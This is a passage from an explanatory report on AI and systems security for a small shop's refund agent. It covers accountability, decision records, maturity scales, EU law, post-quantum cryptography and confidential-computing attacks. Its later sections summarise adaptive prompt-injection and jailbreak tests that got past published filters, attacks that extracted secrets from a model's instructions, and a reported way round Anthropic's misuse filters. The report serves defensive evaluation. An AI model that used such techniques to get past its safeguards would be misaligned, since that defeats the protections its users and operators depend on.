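### Who decides

Fewer than half of Zeltser and Yu's respondents said that the chief information security officer (CISO) or central security leadership was mainly accountable for AI security decisions. One in eight said that several leaders shared the responsibility with no main owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable. Respondents in this last group were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. This doesn't show that naming an owner improves protection, because the group was only about 40 of the 300 respondents, and a company that has just started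 using AI may lack both an owner and controls.

IANS, a security research company, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm, asked 514 CISOs who was accountable for AI governance, which is broader than AI security. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the CISO was accountable at 26% of companies with revenue under $1 billion and 7% of those with $10 billion or more. The largest companies accounted for 73 of the responses, so the 7% represents about five people. Between 15% and 19% of CISOs, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable.

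Smaller companies often make AI security part of somebody's existing job. Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, reports that 6% of companies under $1 billion have a head of AI security. Hinton gives the same figure for companies where the role is someone's whole job, and reports that another 38% combine it with other duties. A shared job would be the realistic choice for the shop.

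Whoever holds the job needs the power to act on it. *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (TechTarget, 2026) reports experts' view that a CISO's authority must match their accountability. At the shop, the security lead can recommend a smaller refund limit, but the head of customer service runs the agent and pays for its mistakes. It would make sense for the head of customer service to own the decision, and for the security lead to provide the evidence and be able to pause the agent in an emergency. Because customer service also benefits from the automation, the managing director should approve any risk above an agreed amount.

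### The decision record

A decision record is a short note of what the team chose and why. For the filter, it might contain the following:

| Entry | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Gap | Nothing checks customers' email before the model reads it |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Evidence | A published attack success rate of 0.5% against a fixed list of attacks; the shop's own trial has not started |
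| Accepted risk | Up to $500 a month in wrongful refunds, with refunds going only to the original card |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model changes |
| Condition for removal | The filter blocks more than one genuine email in 200, or stops fewer than half of the attacks in a repeated test |

The evidence entry should separate other people's results from the team's own, and include a judgement of how mature the defence is. Many organisations would have few results of their own to enter. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reported that 71% of CISOs had not tested their AI systems at all.

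Stating the accepted risk in money lets the owner compare it with actual losses each month. It also makes the record easier to combine with others. If five teams each accept $500 a month, someone should know that the company has accepted $2,500 a month. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, describes how lists of technology risks can feed into an organisation's overall view of its risk.

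A review date matters more here than for most software. Jake Williams, an adviser at IANS, calls today's choices of AI tools "inherently temporary" and expects that the right tool in 18 months will probably look nothing like those now on sale. The team should write down the condition for removing the filter before installing it, when nobody yet has a purchase to defend. It should also decide what will replace the filter if it fails or has to be removed. GAO's policy options include such a fallback, which can be a set of fixed rules or a manual procedure. The shop, for example, could switch off the agent's refund tool and have staff issue refunds by hand.

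## Judging whether a security technology is ready

The shop's decision record should include a judgement of how mature the filter is. Two scales from outside computer security can help, one from engineering and one from German law.

### Two scales of maturity

NASA began using technology readiness levels in the 1970s to judge whether a technology was fit for a space mission. The scale now has nine levels. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. By level 4 the technology works in a laboratory, and by level 7 a prototype works in the setting where people will use it. At level 9 the technology has succeeded in regular operation. The shop's filter has working code and a test against a fixed list of attacks, which puts it at about level 4. A trial on copies of old email would bring it to level 5 or 6, and shadow mode on live email would bring it to level 7.

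German law has three levels of technical standard, which the Federal Constitutional Court set out in a 1978 ruling on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. Generally accepted practice is what most practitioners in a field already consider right and use. The state of the art is stricter, because it includes the most effective measures available even if most practitioners haven't adopted them yet. The state of science and research is stricter still. It requires whatever precautions researchers currently consider necessary, and if nobody can build them yet, the authorities must refuse the licence.

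TeleTrusT, a German association for IT security, applies these steps to security products in its guideline on the state of the art. Experts grade each measure on how widely specialists recognise it and how well it has proved itself in practice. A measure with low grades on both is classed as research, one with high grades on both is generally accepted practice, and the state of the art lies in between. Measures move from research towards accepted practice as they age, so a measure can stop being state of the art without getting any worse. The allow-list on the shop's agent would get high grades on both, while the filter would get a low grade for practice, however good its paper is.

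### What "state of the art" demands in law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to the shop if it sells to people in the EU, because customers' emails and orders are personal data. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. When choosing measures, the shop must consider the state of the art, the cost, what it does with the data, and how likely and how serious the harm to people could be. It would struggle to justify ignoring an established, affordable defence, but it doesn't have to buy the best one on the market at any price. Article 32 also calls for regular tests of whether the measures work.

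NIS2, the EU's directive on the cyber security of important services, has similar wording in Article 21. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and cloud computing, so it probably covers a small shop's cloud provider but not the shop itself. Covered organisations must consider the state of the art, relevant standards and cost, and act in proportion to their size, their exposure and the harm an incident could do. Article 21 also lists minimum measures, including supply-chain security, a way to assess whether the measures work, and a policy on cryptography.

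Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems must have an appropriate level of cyber security throughout their lives and resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must include measures against tampering with training data or ready-made components, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality. The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks, so an organisation that can't prevent prompt injection can still detect and respond to it. Article 8 requires developers to take the "state of the art" into account in meeting all the requirements for high-risk systems.

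None of these laws requires a team to install an untested filter. A team that decides against one should still write down why, because the filter may move from research to the state of the art within a year or two.

### Why a long record can mislead

Readiness levels suit a pump or a heat shield because the conditions it has to withstand change little from year to year, but a security defence has to withstand attackers who study it. A defence can stay at level 9, the highest, for years because no skilled attacker has tried to break it, and then fail within hours when one does. Testers who adapted their attacks got past some guardrails that were already on sale.

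TeleTrusT's grades have a similar weakness, since specialists can recognise a measure and thousands of organisations can use it before anyone attacks it seriously. A team should also find out who has tried to break the defence, for how long and with what access. The new encryption methods that governments are now adopting have been unusually well tested in this way.

### Eight years of public attack

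Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. The widely used methods, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers but that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography replaces those problems with ones that should be hard for both kinds of computer. No quantum computer that large is publicly known, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when one exists.

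NIST chose its post-quantum standards through an open competition. *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, from the NCCoE, a centre within NIST, dates the start of the process to 2016. NIST accepted 69 submissions as complete in the first round and published the designs so that anyone could try to break them. *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a page that NIST still updates, lists six public conferences on the candidates between 2018 and 2025. NIST released the first three standards on 13 August 2024 (NIST, 2024), including ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a program.

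SIKE, a candidate method for agreeing on keys, reached the fourth round in July 2022, when its central idea had been public for 11 years. A few weeks later, the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a secret key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. The secret in SIKE is a long path between elliptic curves. Each side also published extra points on its curve, which the other side needed to arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 and those points to test whether a guess at one step of the path was right. An attacker could then work out the path step by step, with only a few guesses at a time, instead of having to guess the whole path at once, which is infeasible.

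Like SIKE, the signature finalist Rainbow failed late in the competition. Ward Beullens broke it earlier in 2022, in a weekend on a laptop. Both breaks are an argument for the competition, because they came before NIST had made either scheme a standard. They also show that experts can study a scheme for five years and miss a fatal flaw.

AI models now find such flaws too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST competition. The model worked on the attack for about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), and cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The two larger versions remained impractical to attack. Anthropic had shown HAWK's designers the attack in June, and they withdrew the scheme 17 hours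 after the public announcement, according to qtonicquantum, a vendor's newsletter. HAWK had by then passed two rounds of expert review, so a team can no longer judge a scheme only by how many years it has survived human experts.

### Keeping the old method beside the new

A hybrid key exchange protects against a break like SIKE's. The two computers run an old method, usually an elliptic curve, and a new one such as ML-KEM. Each method produces a secret. Both computers then put the two secrets through a one-way function that mixes them into a single key:

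key = F(old secret, new secret, record of the exchange)

If the software combines the two secrets correctly, an attacker who knows only one can't work out the key, so the key stays secret as long as either method is unbroken. A careless design loses this protection. For example, if a program encrypted half of each message with one secret and half with the other, breaking either method would expose half the text.

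In 2019 Google and Cloudflare ran such a trial of SIKE on some Chrome users' connections, always combining it with an established elliptic-curve method called X25519. Castryck and Decru later broke the same version of SIKE, but anyone who had recorded those connections would still have had to break X25519 to read them.

In an invented example, the old method has a 20% chance of failing while the data still matters, and the new one has a 10% chance. Switching completely to the new method leaves a 10% risk. A hybrid that fails only if both methods fail has a 2% risk, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, since the same AI model could look for weaknesses in both methods. A bug in the software that handles both secrets could also expose them together, even if both methods are mathematically sound.

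Hybrids add little overhead in most settings. Adding the common version of ML-KEM to X25519 increases the key data in a browser's first message from 32 bytes to 1,216, which some old network equipment handles badly. Rules on approved products used to be another obstacle. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for the change, and *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the plan confirms a way for hybrid products to get US government validation.

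### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their designers chose lattices with extra algebraic structure to make the schemes faster. Cryptographers had long wondered whether this structure would help attackers, and on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that uses that structure.

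The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the work before it was published. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the number of operations the attack needs depends on the size n of each structured block and the number of blocks k. For a fixed k, it grows roughly as n^(c log n) for some constant c. This "quasi-polynomial" growth is far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected. If c were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of operations from 2^64 to 2^81. With exponential growth of 2^n, it would rise from 2^256 to 2^512.

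The standards never increase n in this way. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep it at 256 and add blocks when they need more security. At that size, the real attack needs far more computation than the simplified formula suggests. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break the smallest versions. Older attacks need much less computation but are still far out of reach. The panel concluded that the attack comes nowhere near compromising the standards, but it expects others to improve the attack soon. It is not yet known whether those improvements will make the actual standards any easier to break.

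Anthropic also reported that its attempts had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence for the unstructured schemes. Reports of failed attacks are rare and useful, so the panel asked AI companies to publish more of them and to state how much effort went into each attempt.

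On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to move to them faster, starting with high-risk and critical systems. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised people who already use the new standards to do nothing for now. For them, a rushed change of keys or settings carries more risk than the attack does. NIST was mainly addressing people who still rely on the old methods, so the two recommendations don't conflict.

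The old methods may have a more immediate problem. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the affected methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, has inferred that ordinary computers may be able to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). This is informed guesswork, based on the list of methods that the NSA told operators to remove. If it's right, users of hybrids would be relying on the new method to protect them from weaknesses in the old one, which few people had expected.

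### Being able to change

Nobody can know which scheme will fail next, so CIRG also recommended systems that let an organisation quickly replace any single scheme. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto-agility as the ability to replace and adapt cryptographic methods in software, hardware and infrastructure while keeping those systems secure and running.

An organisation first needs to list where it uses cryptography and which methods it uses in each place. Developers then move the choice of method from the program's code to its settings, so that they can change it without rewriting the code. They also test the change in advance, including what happens when only one side of a connection has switched. Finally, they turn the old method off. If both sides still accept a broken method to support old equipment, an attacker who interferes with their first messages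 may be able to make them use it.

The shop can get most of this by keeping its software current. Ryan says most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM. The team should check that the gateway and the connection to the model supplier do too, and ask the cloud provider about its plans. Devices that nobody can update are harder to deal with. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that an executive order has moved the US government's own deadline for the transition from 2035 to 2030. A payment terminal or door lock bought today could easily still be in use then. Soghoian notes that NIST also intends to tighten its timetable for retiring the old methods. But Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised most users to take a measured approach.

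### Confidential computing

Confidential computing aims to protect data while a computer is working on it. Encryption normally protects data on a disk or a network, but a program has to decrypt the data to use it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it from memory. A model owner who rents machines from a cloud provider must therefore trust the provider with the weights.

A processor with this feature sets aside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. It encrypts everything the area writes to memory with a key that never leaves the chip. It also stops all other software, including the operating system and the software that divides the machine among customers, from reading the area's contents. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a shared one. Nvidia offers a similar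 feature on the graphics processors that do most of the computation for a large model.

The owner of the weights also needs to know that the protected area exists and contains the right program, and attestation is meant to prove it. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, puts it in a report with details of the processor's own security updates, and signs the report with a key that only a genuine chip should have. The owner checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights. The report can be trusted only if the signing key stays inside the chip.

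This technology has been on the market for about a decade and the largest cloud providers sell it, which would put it at readiness level 9. But in 2025 researchers broke important parts of it with cheap home-made hardware.

The TEE.fail attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the data passing between them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built one for DDR5, the current type of server memory, for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and a server's owner has both.

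The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place in memory always looks the same when encrypted. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of encrypted values, watched which ones appeared while an Intel processor in a fully updated machine was signing a report, and worked out the processor's attestation key. With that key, they could forge a valid report for any computer, including one with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from somebody else's machine, and ran a language-model application outside any protected area while making it appear to run inside one.

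Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, alters memory traffic instead of just recording it. The attack works on DDR4, the previous generation of memory, and uses a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The module behaves normally while the machine starts up, so it passes the checks. The attacker then flips a switch, and the module silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). This lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents, and on Intel's SGX it gives full read and write access to protected data.

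Intel and AMD both replied that they do not claim these products protect against physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Intel (2025) pointed out that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It also declined to issue a CVE number for Battering RAM or a related attack called WireTap, so a team that follows only CVE records would not have heard of either attack from Intel.

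Intel offered a partial remedy for Battering RAM, an integrity mode in its newer Xeon processors that helps detect redirected memory. This kind of check looks for altered data, so it is unlikely to stop an attacker who only reads data, as in TEE.fail. In their summary of TEE.fail for a 2026 security conference, Chuang and colleagues reported that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of current processors through an update, and that they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some services have begun to check where a processor is, or to accept only processors they know to be in secure buildings.

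These attacks leave a good deal of the protection in place:

| Threat | What confidential computing still does |
|---|---|
| Another customer's program on the same machine | Keeps it out of the protected area, if the processor's updates are current |
| An intruder or administrator who controls the host's software but can't touch the hardware | Keeps the data encrypted, if the customer also checks that the processor is one the cloud provider owns |
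| Someone who can fit a device to the memory | Little on the affected processors |
| A stranger's server that claims to be a protected one | Nothing reliable, unless the customer checks its location or identity as well as its report |
| A prompt injection in a customer's email | Nothing, because the right program is running and reads the email as usual |

The condition about updates matters because researchers have also found attacks that need no hardware. Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog, lists several, including a 2023 attack on AMD's protection and a 2024 attack that extracted model weights. Makers can often fix such flaws with an update, so a customer should check the version in every attestation report.

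### Adding a defence without removing one

The damage from TEE.fail depended on what people had used confidential computing for. A company that runs its model in a guarded data centre it trusts, and adds confidential computing as a second layer, still has the site's physical security. BuilderNet, part of the system behind the Ethereum cryptocurrency, used Intel's protection so that participants wouldn't have to trust the people running the machines. When Chuang and colleagues broke that protection, a dishonest operator could extract secrets and profit from other people's trades undetected.

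An organisation should generally add a new defence in such a way that if it fails, the old protection still works. A hybrid key exchange does this by design, which is why it was reasonable to try SIKE alongside X25519 in 2019. The shop can do it by keeping the refund cap when it installs the filter. This also makes early adoption less risky, since the team can benefit from a promising defence before it is sure the defence works.

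Keeping the old protection doesn't remove the risks of giving a new defence access to data or of staff becoming less careful. The rule therefore works best for a defence like ML-KEM, which adds a calculation but needs no new access to the company's data.

The older layer of a hybrid can also become insecure. If the undisclosed discoveries turn out to have broken elliptic curves, only one of the hybrid's two layers will still be secure, and its users should add another scheme or at least know that they no longer have a backup. This is one reason CIRG wants NIST to standardise more schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are slower.

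### When no defence is ready

Sometimes a developer has no older protection to fall back on. A developer that releases a model able to find and exploit software flaws relies heavily on filters to stop strangers from using it for attacks. If the filters aren't good enough, the developer can still reduce exposure by limiting who gets the model and what it will do for them.

Anthropic tried a partial version of this in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model for general use with filters that passed questions flagged as risky to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the flagged questions were harmless. A small group of security teams and infrastructure companies got the same model with some of the safeguards lifted.

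Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for everyone to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way round the filters. Testers had spent thousands of hours on those filters before launch without finding a method that worked across a wide range of tasks. In Anthropic's view, the demonstrated technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws, and perfect resistance is probably not possible for any developer at present. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that access returned in July with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how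 well the filter would block a new one.

In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until its misuse filters improve. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes a passage that describes the filters as "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, presents such steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as a demonstration of what the law should require. Anthropic also delayed its own staff's full use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

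Withholding a model protects against misuse by the public, however skilled the attackers are, because they can't send it anything. It doesn't protect against theft of the weights or misuse of other companies' models. It also keeps the model from people who would use it to find and fix flaws, unless they belong to a selected group. Withholding a model costs the developer money, which makes it hard for one company to sustain alone. Johnson took the essay to mean that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors overtook it. The company decides for itself when the filters are good enough, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether it releases a future model because the filters have improved or because the pressure to sell has grown.

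## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt, and measuring what it costs

The shop's team has only one measure of how well its new filter works, a published test in which 0.5% of attacks got through. That was a static test, which runs a fixed list of known attacks against a defence and counts how many succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees what happened and changes the attack in response, as a real attacker would. Several defences that stopped nearly all attacks in static tests have failed against most attacks in adaptive ones.

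### Why a fixed list misleads

A fixed list of attacks is usually older than the defence it is used to test. The defence's developers have often seen the attacks, and may have trained the defence on them or on similar text. A filter can then score well by learning the phrasing that old attacks share, and an attacker who words the same request differently may get past it.

A low success rate per attempt gives less protection than it seems to. If every malicious email had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, independent of the others, an attacker who sent 500 different emails would have a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^500). Sending them would cost almost nothing.

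### Twelve published defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who had plenty of computing power and could tailor their attacks to each defence. Some of the defences guard against prompt injection, and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules. The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

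The attacks were of four kinds. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a text would help the attacker. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successes. Search methods keep the best attempts so far and have a model produce variations on them. The fourth kind came from people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition to break the defences.

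Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although success rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Static attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three filters, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, failed against more than 90% of attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, failed against 71%. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either.

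Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. MELON is a defence that runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know this and 95% of the time when they did.

On a selected subset of the tests, hundreds of human competitors collectively found a working attack in every scenario, while automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A defence can therefore pass an automated adaptive test and still be open to an inventive person, although any one competitor would not necessarily succeed every time.

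These were demanding tests. When attacking the filters, the search program could see how confident each filter was that a text was malicious, but a stranger writing to the shop could not see this. Nasr and colleagues also chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, and mostly used the same tasks its designers had used to test it. Because the attacks and tasks differed between defences, the percentages can't be used to rank them. The results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how well they would work against an attacker with fewer resources.

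### AutoDojo: a weaker attacker and the price of protection

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a more ordinary attacker, who could plant text in something the agent would read, such as a hotel review, and could see only whether it had worked. It ran the defences with five main models on simulated tasks in banking, workplace chat and travel, and repeated most of the work with two of those models on coding, shopping and everyday errands. For each goal, a commercial model had six rounds to improve the attack by reading the record of earlier attempts, suggesting why they had succeeded or failed, and writing a new one.

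The results for GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly easily misled model, cover 57 user tasks and 389 combinations of a task with an attack:

| Defence | How it works | Clean utility | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Tells the model to ignore instructions in outside text | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
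| PromptGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Deletes suspicious sentences | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Has a model remove injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Allows only tool calls that fit the user's request | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans the steps in advance and has a model check departures from the plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
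| CaMeL | Tracks where data came from and checks every tool call | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Blocks a tool call if a sensitive value came from outside text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

In several rows the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Ma and colleagues counted only newly written attacks to measure what adapting adds. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so a buyer should look at the higher of the two figures.

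PIGuard looked perfect in the static test, but the adaptive attacker beat it in more than a quarter of cases. The better-equipped attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests beat it 71% of the time. The two adaptive tests used different models and tasks, so the attackers' effort may not explain the whole difference. Still, the success rate in an adaptive test is only a minimum, because an attacker with more time may do better.

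Defences that restrict the agent's actions or track where data came from held up better, because they don't have to recognise an attack. If outside text can't supply the account number for a payment, it doesn't matter how innocent the text looks. CaMeL stopped every attack in this test, but with it the agent completed only 15 of the 57 ordinary tasks, compared with 38 without a defence. ROPE kept attack success low with only a small loss of utility. But four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE, so an outside test would be useful.

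The benefit of a defence also depends on the model it protects. On Claude Haiku 4.5, adaptive attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time with no defence and 1.5% with DRIFT, a difference of one success in 389 attempts. DRIFT also reduced clean utility from 70.2% to 45.6%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 1.5% rate, but a buyer who didn't see the undefended rate would credit DRIFT with the model's own resistance.

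Most of the loss under DRIFT was in one kind of work. With Haiku, the agent went from completing 20 of the 21 workplace-chat tasks to 8, but on banking tasks it improved from 9 of 16 to 12. The loss under Progent varied even more between sets of tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, it lowered clean utility by less than four points in the first set, but from 46.7% to 6.7% in the set with coding, shopping and errands. The average loss in someone else's test is therefore a poor guide to the loss in the shop's mailbox.

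Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much each request left to outside text, and found that vaguer requests were riskier. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had stated the action and all its details, 31.1% when the agent had to look up some details, and 54.2% when the user had asked it to do whatever a document said. The last figure comes from only four user tasks. When the agent is told to follow a document, malicious text can pass as ordinary content, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions may find none. In the second set of tasks, the pattern appeared again for coding and shopping but not for everyday errands. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% for all three kinds of request in the first set.

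The shop's agent has a very vague standing instruction, which is to deal with what customers write. The team could narrow it to finding the order, checking it against the refund policy, and either refunding it or passing it to staff. None of these experiments compared vaguer and more precise versions of the same task, so it is uncertain how much this would help. But the change would take little work and would also make the agent easier to test.

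Ma and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. They also tuned their attacks on Progent and DRIFT using a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test. An attacker who tuned against the final configuration might do better.

### Checks outside the model

Progent is an out-of-band defence, meaning that software outside the model controls which actions are allowed. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it on a small open model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, using eight user tasks from each of three sets. Over three runs, Progent reduced the average success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically to beat Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that disguising the attack from Progent also made the agent less likely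 to obey it. An adaptive attack that succeeds less often than a static one may just be a weak attack.

The results are preliminary for other reasons too. In one of the three sets, the model never fell for an attack even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the other two. Three runs on the same tasks show that the result is repeatable, but not that it would hold for other tasks or a stronger model. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on this approach. They did report that, under attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it, and that it needed about 15 times as many calls to a model with Progent.

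An output filter, a simpler check outside the model, did very well at the narrower job of keeping secrets from leaking. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, including a login token, into a model's instructions. A second model tried to extract them, sending ten attacks a round and revising them after each round. The researchers tested nine configurations, from no protection to all the defences combined. Used alone, every defence that relied on instructions to the model, such as security rules or labels around the user's text, eventually leaked all three secrets, as did a screen for suspicious input. The two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing in 500 rounds.

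The output filter is ordinary software that blocks any reply containing text from the model's instructions. Deep and colleagues reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which add up to 30,000. Such a filter suits this task because the owner knows exactly what text must not get out. An attacker can ask for a key in many ways, but the key is one fixed string of characters, and the attacker can't persuade a text-matching program to ignore it.

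The perfect score partly reflects how Deep and colleagues measured leaks. Like the filter, their scoring program looked for exact text, so a reply that reworded or encoded a secret could have passed the filter and still counted as no leak. The attacking model learned from the same scores, so it had little reason to try to elicit such replies. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs would miss them. Most of the group work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing and which the paper recommends.

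The shop could use an output filter to keep its access keys out of replies, though leaving the keys out of the prompt would be safer. The filter wouldn't help with wrongful refunds, because a refund that an attacker has talked the agent into contains the same kind of order number and amount as a genuine one, with no secret text to match.

### What a run of failed attacks can prove

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for a test in which nothing went wrong. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n. To see why, call the true rate p. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

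(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 300 attempts and no successes, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 1%. With 50 attempts it is about 6%, so a supplier whose filter stopped all 50 attacks in a demonstration has shown rather little. A claim of 0.5% would require 600 attempts with no successes.

The rule assumes that the attempts don't influence one another and that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. An attacker who adapts breaks both assumptions. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, the input screen went 38 rounds, or 380 attacks, without a serious leak. The rule would have put the rate of serious leaks below 0.8%, but the screen failed in the next round. The defence that put security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 276 rounds before it failed, which would have given a bound of about 0.1%. The attacking model was learning throughout, and once it found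 a wording that worked, it could send similar ones again.

Human attackers can also break a defence that holds at first. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what goes into and comes out of a model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days. Four people did on the sixth and seventh days, although the filters had not changed.

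Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks: 4.7% success after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the later figures would be 38% and 99%. One likely reason is that some targets are much harder to break than others, however often the attacker tries. A buyer should therefore ask for the success rate after many attempts, because nobody can calculate it reliably from the rate for one.

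The rule works much better for a filter's mistakes on genuine messages, because customers asking about a late parcel aren't trying to set off the filter, and next month's emails will be fairly similar to last month's.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company receives a million messages, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

| | Attacks | Genuine messages | Total |
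|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.9%) are real. If staff spend a minute on each alarm, they will need 168 hours to find those 95 attacks. If the company instead blocks flagged messages automatically, it will block about 105 harmless messages for every attack it stops.

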